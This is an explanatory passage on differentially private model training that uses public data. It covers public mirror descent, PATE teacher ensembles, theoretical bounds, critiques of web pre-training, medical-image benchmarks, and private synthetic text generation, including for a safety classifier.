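Pre-training uses the public data once. *Public mirror descent* keeps using them during private training. In the version that Amid, Ganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Public Data-Assisted Mirror Descent for Private Model Training*, proposed, the public data determine how far each noisy step can move the model in each direction. With g for the noisy private gradient and Ψ for the loss on public data, the next parameters are the w that minimises

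η g · w + Ψ(w) − Ψ(wₜ) − ∇Ψ(wₜ) · (w − wₜ)

The first term favours a step against the private gradient. The other terms penalise larger steps, especially in directions where the public loss curves steeply. For example, if a model has two parameters, a and b, and the public loss is ½(10a² + b²), the step is −ηg₁/10 for a and −ηg₂ for b, where g₁ and g₂ are the corresponding components of the private gradient. Equal noise in both components therefore moves a only a tenth as far as b.

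Solving this exactly is slow for a neural network, so Amid and colleagues approximate it with a weighted average of the noisy private gradient and an ordinary public gradient. They compared this method with DP-SGD applied to a model pre-trained on the same public data. On Stack Overflow posts, with 0.03 percent of users counted as public, their method's accuracy at predicting the next word was 0.57 percentage points higher. With 4 percent of the training images counted as public, its test loss was more than 5 percent lower on CIFAR-10 and 7 percent lower on EMNIST.

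These gains are small and depend on public data from the same source as the private data. If the public loss is steep in a direction the model needs to move to learn the private task, the method slows useful learning in that direction as well as reducing noise. Amid and colleagues prove nothing about that case, though their method beat an earlier one in a few experiments with public data from a different source.

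### Private teachers label public inputs

In PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, the final model never trains on private data at all:

1. The trainer divides the private data into separate parts and trains a *teacher* model on each.
2. Every teacher votes on the label of an unlabelled public input.
3. The trainer adds noise to the vote counts and takes the label with the highest noisy count.
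4. A *student* model trains on the public inputs with these labels.

One person's record affects only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per input. Suppose 250 teachers vote 180, 50 and 20 for three classes, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. The noise changes the winner in only about 1 percent of cases. If the vote is 105, 100 and 45, the noise puts the second class ahead of the first almost half the time. Teachers are more likely to split like this when the public inputs don't resemble their own data.

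The trainer can then use the labelled public inputs in any way, and anything the student memorises word for word is public. But every answer uses up privacy budget, so the trainer can label only a limited number of inputs. Each teacher also learns from a small share of the data, which is 200 images if 50,000 private images are split among 250 teachers.

### How many public examples are needed?

Public data can make differentially private learning possible where private data alone is not enough. Suppose a model has to learn only the blood pressure above which patients fall ill. This is trivial without privacy, but if the pressure can be any real number, no quantity of private records is enough to learn the cut-off with differential privacy. Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, showed that a few public readings solve the problem, even without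 labels saying who fell ill. A hundred readings divide the scale into 101 intervals, and choosing one of them privately is easy.

Their general result uses the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For a single cut-off, d is 1. To get within α of the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve, a trainer needs roughly

d/α public examples and d/α² private ones.

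For the cut-off and an α of 1 percent, this means about 100 public readings and 10,000 private records, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Learning from labelled public data alone would take about 10,000 public examples. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) showed that some tasks need about d/α public examples, so that number can't fall much further.

Labelled public data help less than one might expect in private optimisation, where the trainer adjusts d parameters to reduce a bowl-shaped loss. (Here d no longer means the VC dimension.) Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024), in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization*, proved that in the worst case the remaining error is at least about

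min{1/√n_pub, 1/√n + √d/(nε)}

where n_pub is the number of public examples and n the number of all examples. The first expression is what the trainer gets by ignoring the private data, and the second is what it gets by treating all the data as private. No cleverer combination can beat the better of the two by more than a constant factor. Take a million parameters, ε = 1 and 10,000 public examples. With 100,000 examples in all, the two expressions are 0.010 and 0.013, so the private data are not worth using. With a million examples, the second falls to 0.002.

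This doesn't contradict the success of pre-training, because the theorem is about the worst case, neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and a constant factor can matter a lot in practice. Ullah and colleagues also found a better use for *unlabelled* public examples. For linear models, about n_priv × ε of them are enough to find a small space in which to train, where n_priv is the number of private examples. The error then no longer depends on the number of parameters.

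All these results assume that the public and private data come from the same distribution. If they don't, the privacy guarantee still holds, because Alon and colleagues' definition requires it to hold for every possible public dataset. But the accuracy guarantee may fail. If all 100 public blood pressure readings came from healthy young people, the true cut-off could lie above every one of them, and the readings wouldn't help locate it.

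Some tasks tolerate more mismatch between the public and private data. *Private Distribution Learning with Public Data* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2023) shows that a number of public examples proportional to d is enough for privately estimating a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, even if the total variation distance between the public and private data is as large as one third. The public examples are used only to produce a list of candidate distributions, and the private data are then used to choose the best one. With fewer than d public examples, the task is impossible under the strictest form of differential privacy, however many private examples there are. The result is theoretical for now because the procedure could take exponentially long to run.

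*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a small network that pre-trains on public data and then trains privately on a rotated version of the same distribution. Pre-training can make this network perform worse than training it from scratch. According to the paper, more than 45 percent of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and 3 percent from China and India.

### The case against web data

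Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was. In one of their examples, a man named Peter W. put his phone number in a document that ended up online, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, memorised it. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1, the model might still complete "The phone number of Peter W. is" correctly. This wouldn't violate the privacy guarantee, which covers only the users' messages. Web data can also include text that people never chose to publish. GPT-2's training data included a chat of several thousand messages about politics whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it.

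Their second objection is that researchers test public pre-training on tasks that are too easy. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also occur in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize the kinds of objects in the "private" images. Tramèr and colleagues point out that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web images and captions, was 96.2 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 without training on any of it. Tests on CIFAR-10 therefore can't show whether we live in what they call "Transfermania", where public data represent sensitive tasks well, or "Privacyland", where public data don't.

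Some recent papers still take their public data from the same dataset as their private data. *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (2025) used 4 percent of the training set as public data in two of its four tests. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) split single datasets into public and private halves in its main experiments, and tested a distribution shift from ImageNet to CIFAR-10.

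VaultGemma is the most direct answer to the first objection, because the guarantee covers its web data too. Google's researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text. The price was accuracy:

| Model | Easy science questions | Trivia questions |
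|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, no privacy | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, no privacy | 51.1% | 6.0% |

*VaultGemma* puts the lag at roughly five years. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and because each copy counts separately, the guarantee for text that appears seven times weakens to ε = 14. A phone number that appears on many web pages has even less protection.

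### Tests on tumours and retinas

In reply to the second objection, Thaker and colleagues chose three tasks that a CLIP model couldn't already do well. Without further training, its accuracy was 51.2 percent at detecting tumours in tissue images, where guessing gives 50 percent, 1.6 percent on a 62-class set of satellite photographs, and 56.3 percent on a 45-class set. Private training on top of its features beat private training from scratch on all three tasks, by up to 67 percent.

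Thaker and colleagues explain this with a model in which the public and private tasks have different answers but depend on the same few features. Public data can then reveal those features even if they contain no information about the private labels. However, the large gains came from the satellite photographs, while the gain on the tumour images, the only medical task, was at most 4 percent.

Two of the original critics, Tramèr and Kamath, helped build a harder benchmark. The benchmark, from *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026), uses chest X-rays and EyePACS, a set of retina photographs that show five degrees of diabetic eye disease. The table gives the AUC on EyePACS, where guessing scores 50 percent.

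| Public data | What trained privately | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide-ResNet, from scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| None | Small network on hand-designed features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | The whole Wide-ResNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| LAION, 2 billion web images | Small network on CLIP features | 65.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

Pre-training on everyday photographs clearly improved results on retinal images. The gain over the best method without public data was 13 points at ε = 8 but only 6 at ε = 1, where privacy is stricter. One likely reason is that features learned from everyday photographs need a lot of adjustment to suit retinal images, and strong noise prevents it. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, hand-designed features even beat both kinds of pre-trained features when only a linear classifier was trained on top.

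Mokhtari and colleagues also tried a set of techniques that had raised the accuracy of differentially private training on CIFAR-10 from 50.8 to 79.7 percent. Results on the medical images were mixed, as the critics had predicted.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports an earlier and seemingly more favourable result on the same chest X-ray collection, with an AUC of 86.3 percent at ε = 1 after large-scale pre-training. Tramèr and colleagues count this as evidence for Transfermania, but note that the 2023 paper gives no result without pre-training. Mokhtari and colleagues reached 78.2 percent at ε = 1 without public data. If the two tests scored the same diseases, pre-training would add about eight percentage points.

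Public data from the same field are more reliable. When Chen and colleagues chose the proportions for a mixture of other chest X-ray data, the gain in AUC over equal shares was largest under the strictest privacy setting, at 0.037 for ε = 1 compared with 0.029 for ε = 5. The source images were already chest X-rays, so the private training steps had less to correct.

### Synthetic records from private ones

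DP-SGD can also train a generator that produces artificial records for engineers to read and other models to learn from. The generator can produce any number of records without further privacy loss. Unlike text written from a description, these records draw on the real ones.

Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, describe how Google generated such data with a language model of 8 billion parameters. They compared three ways to fine-tune the model privately. The first trained all the parameters. The second, LoRA, added two thin matrices to each large one and trained only those, about 20 million parameters. The third trained only 41,000 parameters at the model's input. According to the noise formula, LoRA needs 20 times less noise than full fine-tuning, and the third method needs 440 times less. LoRA still produced the best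 data, because 41,000 parameters were too few to learn the style and content of the private text.

They tested the data by training classifiers to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. In many cases, a classifier trained on the synthetic reviews did better than one trained with DP-SGD on the real ones. Kurakin and Ponomareva suggest that the generator's public training explains this. The critics' second objection applies here too. The generator's public training data did not include these reviews, but it did include a lot of English text from the web, where reviews are common.

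A much smaller generator can work if the proportion of documents on each topic is measured separately. *Beyond billion-parameter burdens* (Wu, 2025) describes CTCL, which uses a 140-million-parameter model. The method sorts Wikipedia into about 1,000 topics, each with ten keywords, and trains the generator on public text to write documents from descriptions. It then counts the private documents on each topic, adds noise to the counts, and privately fine-tunes the generator to write those documents from the keywords. Finally, it generates documents on each topic in the measured proportions. Adding keywords halved the loss of a model trained on the output, and public pre-training halved it again.

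CTCL kept improving as ε or the number of synthetic documents grew, while a version of Private Evolution, which selects texts by private votes, stopped improving at about 10,000 documents. However, CTCL will assign unsuitable keywords to private documents on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### Safety training on text that staff may not read

Google has used synthetic records to train a classifier that detects inappropriate content in the output of a language model on phones. Training it requires examples of unsafe content, which are among the most sensitive texts a company holds. Google's engineers therefore fine-tuned a generator with differential privacy on internal examples, used it to produce a synthetic version of them, and trained the classifier on the synthetic texts. They could also filter these texts, add variations and mix in other data.

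Kurakin and Ponomareva don't report this system's ε or the classifier's accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how strong the privacy guarantee is or how much unsafe content the classifier misses. The Yelp results are a poor guide, because unsafe content is probably much rarer than reviews in a generator's public training data. Developers often remove it, as Google did for VaultGemma. The generator then has to learn more from the private examples, and the noise does more harm.

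The guarantee also makes new kinds of abuse harder to find. Suppose one user invents a code word for selling drugs, and a generator trained without that user's messages would write the word in one text in a million. At ε = 1, training on the messages can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. If ten users write the word, the limit rises to about 2 percent, but the generator may stay far below it. Engineers who read only the synthetic texts will probably learn of the code word only after it has spread. To catch it sooner, they would need another source, such as reports from users who agree to let staff read the messages.
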